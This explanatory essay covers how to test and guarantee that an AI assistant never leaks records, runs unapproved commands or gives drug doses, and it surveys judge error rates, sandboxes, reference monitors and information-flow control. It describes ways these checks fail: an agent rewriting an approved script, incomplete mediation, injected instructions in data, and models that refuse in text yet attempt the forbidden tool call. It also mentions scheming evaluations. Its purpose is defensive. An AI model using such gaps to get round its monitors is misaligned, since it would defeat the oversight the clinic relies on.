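# Testing AI Systems for the Absence of Behaviours

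## Why a clean test record does not prove that a behaviour is absent

Some requirements for an AI system are negative, meaning the system must never do a certain thing. Passed tests are the usual evidence that a system works, but they support a negative requirement much less than they support an ordinary one.

Suppose a medical clinic uses an assistant built on a large language model to read patient records, send email and run report scripts. The clinic forbids the assistant to send a record outside the clinic, run a command that is not on an approved list, or tell a patient a drug dose. A single occurrence of any of these forbidden behaviours is a violation.

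The clinic's engineers test the assistant before release. Each unit of testing, or trial, is one session, in which a violation either occurs or does not. A detector (a rule, a program, another model or a person) decides whether one occurred. Suppose the engineers run 10,000 trials and the detector flags none of them. This result does not prove that the assistant never commits a violation.

If the claim is that an AI system never emails records to outside addresses, one such email disproves it, but clean test sessions prove it only if they cover every case that could arise. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that program testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence!" He drew this conclusion from the example of a machine at his university, which had a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers. There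 are 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, and although each took only some tens of microseconds, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. A tester who treats the multiplier as a black box can therefore only sample the multiplications, and may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra's remedy was to reason from the circuit's internal structure.

Taken literally, the remark is too strong. Hillel Wayne, in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, points out exceptions. A tester can try every input if there are few enough. When inputs fall into classes, and someone has proved that a correct result for one member of a class implies correct results for the rest, one test per class is enough. The clinic can get close to this with its second prohibition. If a short program compares every command, character by character, with a list of twelve approved ones, an engineer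 can read the program and prove that it treats all unlisted commands alike. No comparable division of inputs is available for the language model behind the program.

### Safety properties

Computer scientists call a requirement of this form a safety property. Leslie Lamport introduced the idea informally in 1977 as the requirement that some "bad thing" does not happen while a program runs. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives a formal definition. It treats a run of a program as an infinite sequence σ of states, and a property P as a set of acceptable runs. P is a safety property if, for every run σ outside P, there is some point i such that any run that begins with the first i states of σ is also outside P.

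A violation of a safety property happens at an identifiable point, so a finite log is enough to show it, and nothing that happens later can undo it. If the assistant sends a record to an outside address, the session remains unacceptable even if the assistant then apologises and asks for the message to be deleted. A liveness property, such as "every patient's question eventually gets an answer", is different because no finite log can refute it, since the answer may still come.

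A finite record shows a violation only if it contains the relevant event. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) checked recorded runs of AI agents (models that act through software tools) against formal rules. How useful the checks were depended as much on what the records contained as on what the rule language could express. If the clinic's log keeps each script's name but not its arguments, it won't show a forbidden command passed as an argument.

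Confidentiality is harder to test because a single run may not show whether a secret has leaked. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, distinguish policies that an observer can judge from one run, such as "no network write after a file read", from policies such as "outsiders learn nothing about the secrets", where whether one run is acceptable depends on what the system does in other runs. Suppose a stranger writes to the clinic asking about a named person, and the assistant replies that it cannot discuss its patients. This reply sends no record, but if the assistant answers "we have nobody of that name" whenever the person is not a patient, the refusal reveals that this person is one. A tester can see the leak only by comparing two sessions. Unlike the clinic's prohibition on sending records, a promise that outsiders can infer nothing from its records would not be a safety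 property, and examining 10,000 sessions one at a time would provide little evidence about whether the clinic kept it.

### Why nobody can test every case

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of K tokens there are K^L sequences of length L. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work the sum for a vocabulary of 50,000 and a length of 20, and get about 9.5 × 10⁹³. Recent vocabularies are larger. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, lists about 200,000 tokens for GPT-5 and 262,000 for Google's Gemma 4, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives an exact figure of 201,088. That last vocabulary yields

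201,088²⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁰⁶

sequences of twenty tokens. A machine that tried a billion of them every second would need nearly 4 × 10⁸⁹ years. Most of the sequences are gibberish, which helps less than one might hope: if only one in 10⁵⁰ made sense, some 10⁵⁶ would remain. And twenty tokens is a sentence or so. A session in which the assistant reads a patient's history runs to thousands.

*Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) reports John Rushby's 1992 explanation of why engineers can infer less from a few tests of software than from a few tests of a bridge. A bridge behaves continuously, so engineers can measure it under a few critical loads and predict how it will behave under the loads in between. Software is discontinuous, so an untested input may produce something quite unlike what similar tested inputs produced. Böhme agrees that software is discontinuous but argues that testing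 can still support conclusions about untested behaviour, because some statistical methods treat testing as sampling from a population of behaviours and do not assume continuity. These methods can support claims about how probable a violation is under a given way of choosing tests, but not about what any particular untested input would do.

### Three sources of variation

The count above still understates the problem, because one input can lead to many cases. What happens in a session also depends on the random choice of output and on the state of the tools and surroundings.

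The input is everything the model receives, including the patient's message, the retrieved records and the clinic's standing instructions. The model uses it to compute a probability for each token in the vocabulary, and the software around the model usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal describe how a small difference at this stage can lead to a different tool call, and then to a different outcome.

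Fixing the random seed does not reliably remove this variation. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) reports sending an identical request 50 times through a provider's interface with the seed fixed; the first three replies contained three different programs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents repeatedly on the same 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs. An agent's success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was used, and the variation persisted at "temperature 0", the setting meant to eliminate the random draw. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% on all five. These figures measure programming success, but the same arithmetic applies to violations. For violations, the "at least once" figure is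 the main concern, and a test suite that runs each case only once does not measure it.

The system's environment also varies. The mailbox and address book may have different contents, or a script may time out. Böhme recommends restoring the whole machine to the same state before every test, which makes trials comparable but weakens claims of absence. If every trial starts from the same address book, a leak that requires two contacts with the same surname may never occur during testing.

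### What 10,000 clean trials might support

People draw at least four different claims from a record like the clinic's, and each needs its own further evidence.

The most modest claim that a clean test record can support is that nobody saw a violation. The log is enough to support this claim, which only describes the detector's output. To claim that no violation happened, the engineers also have to show that the detector would have caught one. For example, a detector that searches outgoing mail for patient numbers will miss a record that the assistant has retold in its own words without the number.

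An assistant can pass a test suite because it was unable to misbehave during the tests. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) includes an automated audit of 200 Chinese and Hindi answers, from four fairly small models, that a judge had marked as non-harmful. Only 40.0% were genuine refusals. In another 51.5%, the model did not proceed because of the language or failed to produce anything usable. *Lumen-bench* (2026), a test of models that call tools, addresses this problem by pairing each harmful task with a harmless one that uses the same tools. The 30 models completed 82.8% of the harmless tasks, so for roughly one pair in six, a clean result on the harmful task may only show that the model could not do it. When five models used to develop the scoring were excluded and only pairs with a completed harmless task were counted, the rate of harmful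 action was 11.24%, with a 95% interval from about 5% to 19%. A clinic testing whether its assistant leaks information by email can similarly confirm that the assistant was able to send ordinary email during the tests, since a mail server failure would also result in no leaks.

A claim that deployment will be clean also covers sessions that have not happened yet. It concerns the violation rate, which is the probability that a trial drawn from a stated population of inputs and conditions contains a violation. If the clinic handles 2,000 sessions a day, 10,000 trials amount to five days of use. If the true rate were one in 50,000, the test would be clean about 82% of the time, but the clinic would still see about fifteen violations a year. The engineers therefore need a numerical bound on the rate, which a clean record can supply under the right conditions, and reason to think that the tests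 resemble real use.

It is easy to misjudge how closely test inputs resemble those a system will meet in use. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, gave 75 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. It gave no unsafe replies in English, but 35 out of 375 replies were unsafe when the same requests were made in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The exact rates are not very reliable, because software did both the translation and the labelling, and the 375 replies came from only 75 distinct requests. Even so, the contrast suggests that a clean test in English may not predict how a system will respond to patients who write in Tagalog. Other failures depend on conditions that a test may not reproduce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives agents' reliance on outdated information as an example of a problem that may appear only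 in real use.

Finally, someone may claim that the behaviour is impossible. No number of trials can prove this. The proof must cover every input, every random draw and every state of the system's surroundings, and it is only as reliable as its premises. Wayne stresses that a proof establishes conformance to a specification. If the clinic's specification defines "outside" by email domain, and a doctor's clinic address forwards automatically to a private account, records can leave the clinic even though the proof is valid.

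Google DeepMind's safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, a structured argument backed by evidence, shows how much a claim of absence depends on its premises. It argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) notes that the case relies heavily on behavioural tests, and that it matters how strongly the results support inability, not just whether the model passed. The reviewers also disputed the premise that severe harm requires stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans. Their counterexample was the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which one faulty software update disabled 8.5 million Windows machines without any concealment.

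### Average case and worst case

A violation rate is an average. If D(x) is the probability that an ordinary session has input x, and q(x) is the probability that a session with that input contains a violation, then the violation rate is the sum of D(x) × q(x) over all inputs. The worst case is the largest value of q(x) over all inputs, which does not depend on D.

A behaviour's average probability over ordinary inputs can be far lower than its probability under attack. Suppose an odd wording makes the assistant forward a record every time but appears in only one ordinary email in a billion. It adds one in a billion to the average, but an attacker who has found it can succeed every time. Attackers can also repeat an input that works only some of the time. If it succeeds 1% of the time and the attempts are independent, 300 attempts give about a 95% chance of at least one success. They can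 spread an attack over several steps that are each harmless alone, which defeats a test that checks actions one at a time. Gaikwad observes that attackers are also not limited to the fixed list of harms that the defender works from.

A random sample of ordinary sessions, even a very large one, is weak evidence about the worst case. Conversely, engineers who find a wording that triggers the behaviour after a million attempts have shown that it can occur, but they have not learned how often patients will use that wording by accident. The average failure rate in ordinary sessions is quite useful to a clinic testing its prohibition on drug doses, because most people who ask about doses are simply patients with a question. It is far less useful for testing whether patient records are protected, since somebody may want to steal them.

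### Four kinds of evidence

Testers have four main kinds of evidence to combine.

Guarantees about components outside the model limit what can happen, whatever text the model produces. For example, a mail gateway can block messages to every outside address. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a more complex component, a monitor that checks an agent's sequence of tool calls against formal rules. However, the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) cautions that runtime monitors give guarantees only one step or a few steps ahead.

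Fuzzing is automated testing that generates or mutates large numbers of inputs and watches for violations. Even if it finds none, the risk that it missed one still has to be estimated.

Canary tokens are unique, made-up secrets, such as an invented patient with an unmistakable reference number. Testers plant them so that if one appears elsewhere, they know it has leaked.

Testers can use the number of trials and violations to estimate or bound the violation rate in the population from which they drew the trials.

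## Defining the forbidden behaviour and detecting it

Before the clinic's engineers can collect any of this evidence, they have to decide what counts as a violation and how rare violations must be. "Never send a record outside the clinic" is clear enough as an instruction to staff, but to test it, the engineers must also decide, for example, whether a blocked attempt counts and whether a patient's first name alone is a record.

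### From a prohibition to a testable claim

Veterinary epidemiologists have worked on a similar problem for some forty years. A country that exports cattle may need to show that its herds are free of a disease, although nobody can test every animal and no test is perfect. In a review of ways to show that a population is free of an infection, Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) list four things that investigators should decide beforehand: what counts as a case, the population, the period, and a "design prevalence", a low level of infection chosen as the reference. The investigators then start from the hypothesis that the disease is present at the design prevalence or above. They reject this hypothesis only if a clean result would be very unlikely if it were true, so the burden of proof falls on whoever claims absence.

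The clinic's claims need the same ingredients, as well as a description of the system, since engineers can replace a model overnight.

| | Patient records | Commands | Drug doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | An email with any part of a patient's record leaves for an address outside the clinic | The machine starts a process whose command is not on the approved list | A reply tells a patient how much of a medicine to take |
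| Trial | One session, including mail still in the queue when the chat ends | One session, including scripts still running when the chat ends | One session |
| Test distribution | Requests sampled from the past three months | Report requests sampled from the past three months | Patients' questions, in the languages in which they arrive |
| Tolerated rate | 2.7 in 10 million | 2.7 in 10 million | 3.3 in a million |

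Each claim also specifies the model's version, its standing instructions, its temperature setting, the tools it can call, and those tools' permissions, because a result for one configuration may not hold for another. The clinic asks for 95% confidence, meaning that a system whose true rate is at or above the tolerated rate would pass the test at most 5% of the time.

The tolerated rate follows from how much harm the clinic is prepared to risk. Suppose it plans to open new branches, expects the assistant to handle 10,000 sessions a day, and accepts at most one expected leak a year. Then the rate must be no higher than

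1 / (10,000 × 365) = 1 / 3,650,000 ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻⁷

or 2.7 sessions in 10 million. For doses the clinic might accept one slip a month, on the ground that most of the doses would be correct, and that gives 12 / 3,650,000, or 3.3 in a million.

An expected count of one leak a year still allows years with two or more. If leaks occur independently at exactly this rate, the chance of a year without any is e⁻¹, about 37%, and the chance of two or more is about 26%. A clinic that wants a 95% chance of a year without leaks needs a rate of about 1.4 in 100 million. Even the weaker target of one expected leak a year would take about 11 million leak-free sessions to support by random trials alone, as a later section explains.

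Setting an acceptable level of harm takes judgment, because no formula supplies it. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* examines polio in Nigeria. The researchers had no firm evidence about how much infection would keep the virus circulating, so they chose a pragmatic threshold of below 1 in 2,000 and repeated the analysis with two less strict thresholds. The clinic could likewise report what its evidence supports at several rates.

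The unit of counting also affects the result. *CI-Work* (2026) tests office assistants on tasks where some of the retrieved material is necessary and some is unsuitable for the recipient. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed on 11.2% of the sensitive details (the leakage rate), but its violation rate, the frequency of breaches, was 27.8%. When the researchers put more items into each task, the leakage rate fell while the violation rate rose. The clinic counts sessions with at least one leak.

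### Text, meaning and effect

The simplest way to define the forbidden behaviour is by exact text. For example, a violation occurs when an outgoing email contains a patient number, or when a reply contains a figure followed by "mg". A short program can apply such a rule identically to every trial. But the rule misses paraphrases, records that the assistant has translated or split between two emails, and instructions such as "take two of the white ones at night". It also gives false alarms, for instance when the assistant repeats a patient's question about 500 mg while declining to answer it.

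A reader may still be able to infer a secret after its text has been removed. In *BodhiPromptShield*, Ma, Wu and Yan (2026) masked sensitive values in records of agents' work and then tried to recover them. They gave a model the masked record, a sensitive fact with its key value blanked out, and four candidates for the blank. Their most thorough masking method left the value readable in 15.2% of cases. Where it had removed the value, the model still chose correctly 64.0% of the time, against 25% by chance. A stranger would rarely have four candidates to choose from, so the researchers also asked a person, who was given no candidates, whether a reader could still learn the fact. The person said yes for 24% to 53% of items, depending on the masking method.

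A definition by meaning covers these cases by counting a message as a violation if its reader would learn something from the record. Someone then has to judge what a reader would learn, and people sometimes disagree. In *CI-Work*, three office workers judged whether an agent's final message had used particular sensitive items, and any two of them agreed 84% to 86% of the time. Asking a narrower question may improve agreement. Ma and colleagues showed two readers one action and one sensitive item at a time and asked whether the action had leaked that item. The readers agreed in 95.8% of 120 cases.

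A test's result can depend as much on the wording of the definition as on the model's behaviour. *PrivacyBench* (2025) counts a leak only when the model reveals the core details of a secret completely and explicitly. If the secret were a diagnosis of lymphoma, a reply that the patient "is seeing our oncology team" would probably not count, but it would under the clinic's definition, which covers any part of a record.

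A definition by effect concerns what the system did, regardless of what it wrote. The effect might be that the mail server sent a packet to an outside address, or that the operating system started a process. This matters because a model can refuse in words and act anyway. *Mind the GAP* (2026) records 266 interactions in which GPT-5.2, under prompts that encouraged tool use, refused a harmful request in its text. In 211 of them (79%), it also attempted the forbidden tool call. Instructions made a large difference, and under prompts that stressed safety, the corresponding figure for Claude was 1.0%. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) used 2,304 prompts to compare refusals in chat with behaviour when tools were available. In the worst case, the two differed for 66% of the requests that a model had refused in chat.

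Effects are the easiest of these events to check because they pass through a few known points, where they can be recorded exactly. Every command has to go through the operating system, which can log the exact string. A program can then compare that string with the approved list, so nobody has to interpret the assistant's wording.

However, a check on effects covers only the channels that engineers monitor. If the assistant can also create calendar invitations, a record may leave in one without appearing in the mail log. Knowing that an email was sent also doesn't reveal what it contained. The clinic sends appointment reminders to outside addresses every day, so the detector still has to tell a reminder from a record. The clinic can avoid this problem by testing for a wider event that is easy to check, such as any outside email that departs from a fixed template. If that event never happens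 and the template cannot carry a record, no record leaves by email.

This shortcut doesn't work for drug doses, because the reply itself is the harm. The clinic has to define a forbidden reply by its meaning and accept a less reliable detector. For the other two prohibitions, it should count blocked attempts separately from successful ones. An email that the gateway stops leaks nothing, but it shows what the model might do if the gateway failed.

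### Correcting for missed violations

A detector's sensitivity, s, is the probability that it flags a trial containing a violation. Its false-positive rate, f, is the probability that it flags a trial containing none. If the violation rate is θ, the detector flags a share p of all trials, where

p = sθ + f(1 − θ), and therefore θ = (p − f) / (s − f).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies this formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening, to language models that grade other models. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when s is close to f. It also warns that reusing values of s and f measured on one model for another assumes that the detector behaves the same way on both models.

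*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the same relation into a pass-or-fail test. People label a small sample to estimate s and f, and a model labels a much larger one. Showing that the failure rate is below α requires the flagged share to fall below f + (s − f)α by a margin that allows for the uncertainty in all the estimates. One worked example uses an α of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 model labels.

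The clinic's tolerated rate is about a million times smaller, which is too small for subtracting an estimated f to work. If engineers estimate f as 6% from 100 harmless sessions, the standard error is about 2.4 percentage points, more than 80,000 times the tolerated rate. Feng and colleagues caution that their approximations may lose precision when failures are rare.

Epidemiologists deal with this by following up every positive result until they have confirmed or refuted it. Meletis and colleagues explain that this is why investigators usually treat false positives as absent. If the clinic's staff read every alarm and discard the false ones, only true detections remain, and these occur at the rate sθ. An upper bound b on the rate of true detections then gives

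sθ ≤ b, and therefore θ ≤ b / s.

For example, 10,000 sessions without a confirmed alarm support a bound of about 3 in 10,000 on the rate of true detections, as a later section explains. If the detector's sensitivity is 80%, the bound on the violation rate is 3 / 0.8, or 3.75 in 10,000. A false-positive rate of 6% would produce about 600 alarms for people to read. If these readers sometimes dismiss a real violation, the sensitivity s must account for their errors too.

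Engineers can measure a detector's sensitivity by planting violations. They prepare sessions in which the assistant sends an invented patient's record or states a dose, mix them with ordinary sessions, and calculate the share of planted sessions that the detector flags. The planted sessions should go through the same logging and formatting as real ones, because those steps can remove a violation before the detector receives it.

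If the detector catches 40 of 50 planted violations, the estimate of s is 80%, but the exact one-sided 95% lower limit is only about 68%. The clinic should use the lower limit, because dividing by an overestimate of s makes the system look safer than it is. The bound in the example then rises from 3.75 to about 4.4 in 10,000. If the detector catches 160 of 200, the lower limit is about 75% and the bound is about 4.0 in 10,000. The limits on b and s each have a 5% chance of error, so together they guarantee only 90% confidence. Using 97.5% limits for both restores 95% overall.

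Even a careful lower limit applies only to violations like the planted ones, which may be easier to catch than real ones. Engineers tend to plant obvious leaks, whereas a real leak may be half a sentence in a long, helpful email. Diagnostic tests can show a similar gap. *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV* reports that an antibody test for this cattle disease had a sensitivity of 83% under experimental conditions but 59% in a preliminary field study in Bulgaria. Later field trials in Serbia and North Macedonia found 75–80%, so the gap is not inevitable. The clinic can reduce the gap in its own tests by planting violations that the assistant produced with its safeguards switched off, and by measuring sensitivity separately for paraphrases, translations and attachments.

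### How often model judges err

When the definition of a forbidden behaviour depends on meaning, the detector is often another language model, known as a judge. Published error rates for judges vary so widely that the clinic cannot safely assume any of them applies to its own judge.

Some judges detect leaked data fairly well. The judge in *AgentLeak* (2026) had a sensitivity of 92.6% and a false-positive rate of 6.2%, but the leaks it missed included paraphrased medical facts, which the clinic needs to catch. In *AgentCIScope* (2026), a judge agreed with human labels on 92.0% of 50 tasks (95% interval 81.2% to 96.8%) and on 95.5% of 157 pieces of protected information. The *PrivacyBench* judge agreed with a human reviewer on 93 of 100 conversations.

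A judge can agree with human annotators most of the time, however, and still have low sensitivity. The judge in *CI-Work* matched the majority of three annotators 88.0% of the time, but 38 of its 43 errors were missed leaks. Those figures imply roughly 360 judgements. If the annotators had found leaks in 100 of them, for instance, 38 misses would mean a sensitivity of only 62%. *CI-Work* therefore treats its reported leakage rates as lower bounds.

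Ma and colleagues had less encouraging results when they checked the judge supplied with PrivacyLens, an existing privacy benchmark, against two independent readers. The readers agreed with each other on 115 decisions, and the judge disagreed with them on 27 of those. The sample deliberately included many cases the judge had flagged, so this is not its error rate in ordinary use. A second judge, which assessed whether masked text still revealed a fact, matched a human annotator on 58.8% of 102 items, barely better than chance given how often each answered yes. This judge's results resembled those of a crude word-overlap measure, so comparing the two automated methods would not have exposed its disagreement with the annotator.

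Models that judge whether output is harmful can be sensitive to style. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four safety judges on 100 answers, half of them harmful. The judges missed between 2% and 50% of the harmful ones. When another model rewrote the answers as stories, one judge's miss rate rose from 12% to 36%, although the human labels did not change. The judge that missed the fewest harmful answers in their original form missed all of them when the researchers added harmless text before and after each one.

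*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with 6,642 human labels on answers that models gave under attack, and found that the judges' accuracy was close to chance. The labellers saw only answers that a fifth judge had already flagged, and they rated just 1,437 of these as harmful. This made the test unusually hard, and it meant the study didn't measure how many harmful answers the fifth judge had missed. For some requests the four judges were almost unanimous and still wrong, which is a reason not to rely on a panel of judges.

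A judge's errors can also be mostly false alarms. In *SARSteer* (2025), people labelled 500 answers from audio-language models without seeing the judge's verdicts. Measured against their labels, the judge had 43 false alarms and 3 misses. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) is the most relevant to the clinic's ban on doses. It found that judges were generally poor at recognising unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at recognising explicit harms such as violence. A polite reply that includes a dose is probably more like the unsafe financial advice than the explicit violence.

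### Signs of a blind detector

A detector can appear to work while missing every defect. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an assistant that takes food and drink orders and was checked by a model judge and an automatic gate meant to stop faulty versions. The gate raised no alarm in 100 conversations where human review confirmed 23 distinct defects.

The judge noted a suspected fault in 125 of 220 conversations, but its scoring form had headings only for intent, brand voice and personalisation. It put 113 of the 114 notes about order confirmation or cart contents under brand voice. The gate did not use these scores and reacted only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks.

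Zhang and colleagues point out that the Rogan–Gladen formula cannot recover the true rate when the detector flags nothing, because it returns zero or less. The bound b / s can still be used in that case, since b stays above zero, but it requires independent evidence that s is also above zero. If a detector catches none of 23 known violations, the lower limit on s is zero and b / s has no finite value.

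The clearest sign that a detector doesn't work is that it fails to flag violations planted to test it. It may fail on only one kind of violation. For example, if it flags every planted leak in the body of an email but none in an attachment, the absence of flags is no evidence that attachments are free of leaks.

A complete lack of false alarms is also suspicious. A detector with a false-positive rate of 6% would raise no alarms in 100 independent harmless sessions only about 0.2% of the time, so it is more likely that the detector has been disconnected. Engineers should also compare how many messages the mail server sent with how many the detector examined, and look for written notes about problems that never became alarms. Staff can also read a random sample of the sessions that the detector passed, though they will miss some violations too. When two of Zhang and colleagues' annotators independently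 read the same 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with only 8 in common.

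## Preventing leaks and actions with components outside the model

A detector's misses matter less if the violation cannot happen. For two of the clinic's three prohibitions, engineers can try to ensure this without predicting what the language model will do. They assume that it may output anything, and try to prove that the ordinary software around it cannot carry out the forbidden act.

This is possible because a model's output is only text until another program acts on it. If the assistant asks to email a record to a stranger, nothing leaves the clinic until a mail program opens a connection. Engineers can read that program's code, restrict what it does and sometimes prove properties of it. In *FLOWSH*, Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) tested defences on the same assumption. Once an attacker's text had reached the model, they let the attacker dictate everything the model wrote, so no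 defence could pass just because the model had resisted.

The approach does little for the ban on drug doses, which needs restrictions on the text the model generates. The next section covers these.

### Permissions, sandboxes and a single check

The simplest barrier is to withhold permissions. Under the principle of least privilege, each component has only the permissions that its task requires. The assistant needs to write only to staff, so its mail account can refuse all outside addresses, while a separate program with no language model sends the appointment reminders. During a patient's session, the assistant's database account can open only that patient's record, which limits how much a leak could reveal.

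An allowlist specifies the permitted items, such as the clinic's twelve report commands, and the software blocks everything else. The list protects the clinic only if each name keeps referring to the same code. An assistant that can edit files could rewrite an approved script and then run it under its approved name. An approved script can also start other programs, and the clinic counts any process outside the list as a violation. The engineers therefore have to make the scripts read-only and apply the list to every process a script starts.

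A sandbox restricts which files and network addresses a program can reach. Kim and colleagues compared several on 17 office tasks, running each task three times with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and nobody available to approve exceptions. In a permissive sandbox, the agent completed 94% of the runs, but all 51 attacks succeeded. A strict sandbox, with read-only files and almost no network access, stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 47% of the runs. With an intermediate setting, the agent completed 76% of the runs and 3 of 39 attacks succeeded. Fixed restrictions face this trade-off because the same action can be harmless or harmful depending on what came before. For example, fetching a public web page is usually harmless, but not if the address contains part of a patient's record.

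Engineers can do better with a check that tracks the session and intercepts every tool call before it takes effect. Security engineers call this a reference monitor. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes how it handles each call. The monitor suspends the call and computes the state the system would be in after the call. If a rule forbids that state, the monitor discards the call and sends the agent the reason. Otherwise the tool runs and the monitor records the new state.

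The monitor has to be separate from the model. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) explains that a rule in the model's instructions cannot serve as the monitor, because the model receives the rule and the untrusted data in one text and may follow an instruction hidden in the data instead of the rule. Using a second model as the monitor does not fully solve the problem, because it still reads text that the agent controls.

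### What engineers must prove about the check

Suppose A is the clinic's list of approved commands and G is the program that allows or refuses a command. The engineers want to show that the machine never starts a process outside A. This follows from three premises:

1. Every request to start a process goes through G.
2. The assistant cannot alter G or A.
3. For every string c, if G(c) = allow, then c is in A.

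The language model appears in none of them, so the conclusion holds for whatever the model writes.

The first premise, which security engineers call complete mediation, is easy to overestimate. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes an operating system that checks agents' tool calls in its kernel. An early version claimed that the check covered all 123 paths from an agent to the system. The author withdrew the claim after a later count found 59 paths, of which the check covered 43. For the recount, a program listed the paths and sent a dangerous request as a dry run to confirm that the system refused it. The clinic can test for refusal in the same way, using a harmless command that is not on its list.

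For the second premise to hold, the monitor must be protected from the agent. The monitor in *Causality Laundering* (2026) runs in a separate process, where the agent cannot change the rules. At the clinic, the approved list should be stored where the assistant's account has no write permission.

Formal proof is most useful for the third premise, which concerns a program's decisions on infinitely many possible strings. In theorem proving, someone states the claim as a mathematical theorem and a computer checks each step of the proof. In *Agenra*, Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) built a monitor whose core is written in Lean, a language for programs and machine-checked proofs. The monitor can enforce rules that depend on earlier calls, such as "send this report once". It counts the send as used before the mail tool runs, so an agent cannot get a second attempt by claiming the first failed.

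Editing rules with limits can have unexpected effects, as an example from Shivakumar and colleagues shows. An agent may delete file B once under one permission and file A once under the next, and the monitor uses the first permission that fits. Somebody then widens the first permission to cover either file. Deleting A now uses up that permission, so the agent can no longer delete A and then B, which was legitimate, but it can delete A twice, which was forbidden. Shivakumar and colleagues' tool checks whether an edit preserves every legitimate sequence. In a set of 51 edits, it certified all 21 that did and none of the other 30. An edit that preserves every legitimate sequence can still allow a forbidden one. For example, raising a limit from one send to two preserves all the old sequences but permits a second send.

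Model checking takes a different route. A program explores every state that a finite description of the system can reach and looks for a forbidden one. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, apply it to an agent's plan before any tool runs. They translate the plan into a set of states and transitions and check formulas such as

AG(send message → recipient trusted),

where AG means "in every state on every path". If the formula fails, the checker returns a path that breaks it, and the agent can use this to repair its plan. To keep the description finite, the translation lets each loop stop or continue at any point. This may lead the checker to reject some safe plans, but it does not hide violations that depend on how often a loop runs.

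Access rules allow a more automatic analysis. *Cedar* (2024) presents an open-source language from Amazon Web Services for writing them. A request succeeds only if at least one "permit" rule matches it and no "forbid" rule does. As *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains, a compiler can translate a set of rules into logic for an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula. The clinic could use the solver to check whether the rules allow any request in which the assistant writes to an outside address. Because the translation is sound and complete, a negative result covers every possible request. The analysis must account for errors, because Cedar ignores a rule that fails with an error during evaluation, so a "forbid" rule that fails does not block the request.

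In all these methods, engineers write the proofs. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) instead requires the agent to supply, with each tool call, a proof that the call complies with an agreed contract. Checking proofs is much easier than finding them, so a small trusted program can do the checking. If the agent can't find a proof, the task may fail, but the contract still holds.

### Noninterference

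Controlling actions is not enough to protect records, because an email to a permitted address may still contain information the recipient should not have. The classic definition of "no leak" is noninterference, which compares what an outsider could observe in two versions of the same situation.

Let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of the clinic's data that differ only in secrets, for example in one patient's diagnosis. The system satisfies noninterference if, for every such pair, every series of messages that an outsider might send, and every observation o that the outsider might make,

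Pr(o | d₁) = Pr(o | d₂).

The outsider then learns nothing about the diagnosis, because everything visible is equally likely either way. The definition uses probabilities because language models choose their output partly at random. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, gave a computer-checked proof of a property of this kind for a small programming language for agents. Their version ignores what an outsider could infer from a run that never finishes, as such guarantees commonly do.

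Full noninterference is too strict for most offices. The clinic's reminders go to people with appointments, so even the arrival of a reminder depends on confidential data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about agents in general, because enforcing noninterference would essentially bar an agent from calling any tool with publicly visible effects once it had called a tool that may read secrets.

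The proof establishes a weaker property called explicit secrecy. For any sequence of steps the agent might follow, with combined effect g on the data, explicit secrecy requires that g(d₁) and g(d₂) agree on everything public whenever d₁ and d₂ do. The agent therefore cannot copy a secret into a public place. But the definition holds the sequence of steps fixed, so it does not cover what an outsider could learn from the agent's choice of steps. If the assistant writes to a specialist laboratory only about patients with a certain diagnosis, the email reveals the diagnosis even if its text is always the same. The proof also treats the model as deterministic.

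### Following a malicious email

Information-flow control puts such definitions into practice. Software labels each piece of data, carries the labels along when data are combined, and checks them before any action with outside effects.

In FIDES, a system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, a label has two parts. Integrity records whether the data come from a trusted source or could contain an outsider's text. Confidentiality lists the people who may read the data. When data are combined, the result is untrusted if any part is, and only people who may read every part may read the result. If Ana, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

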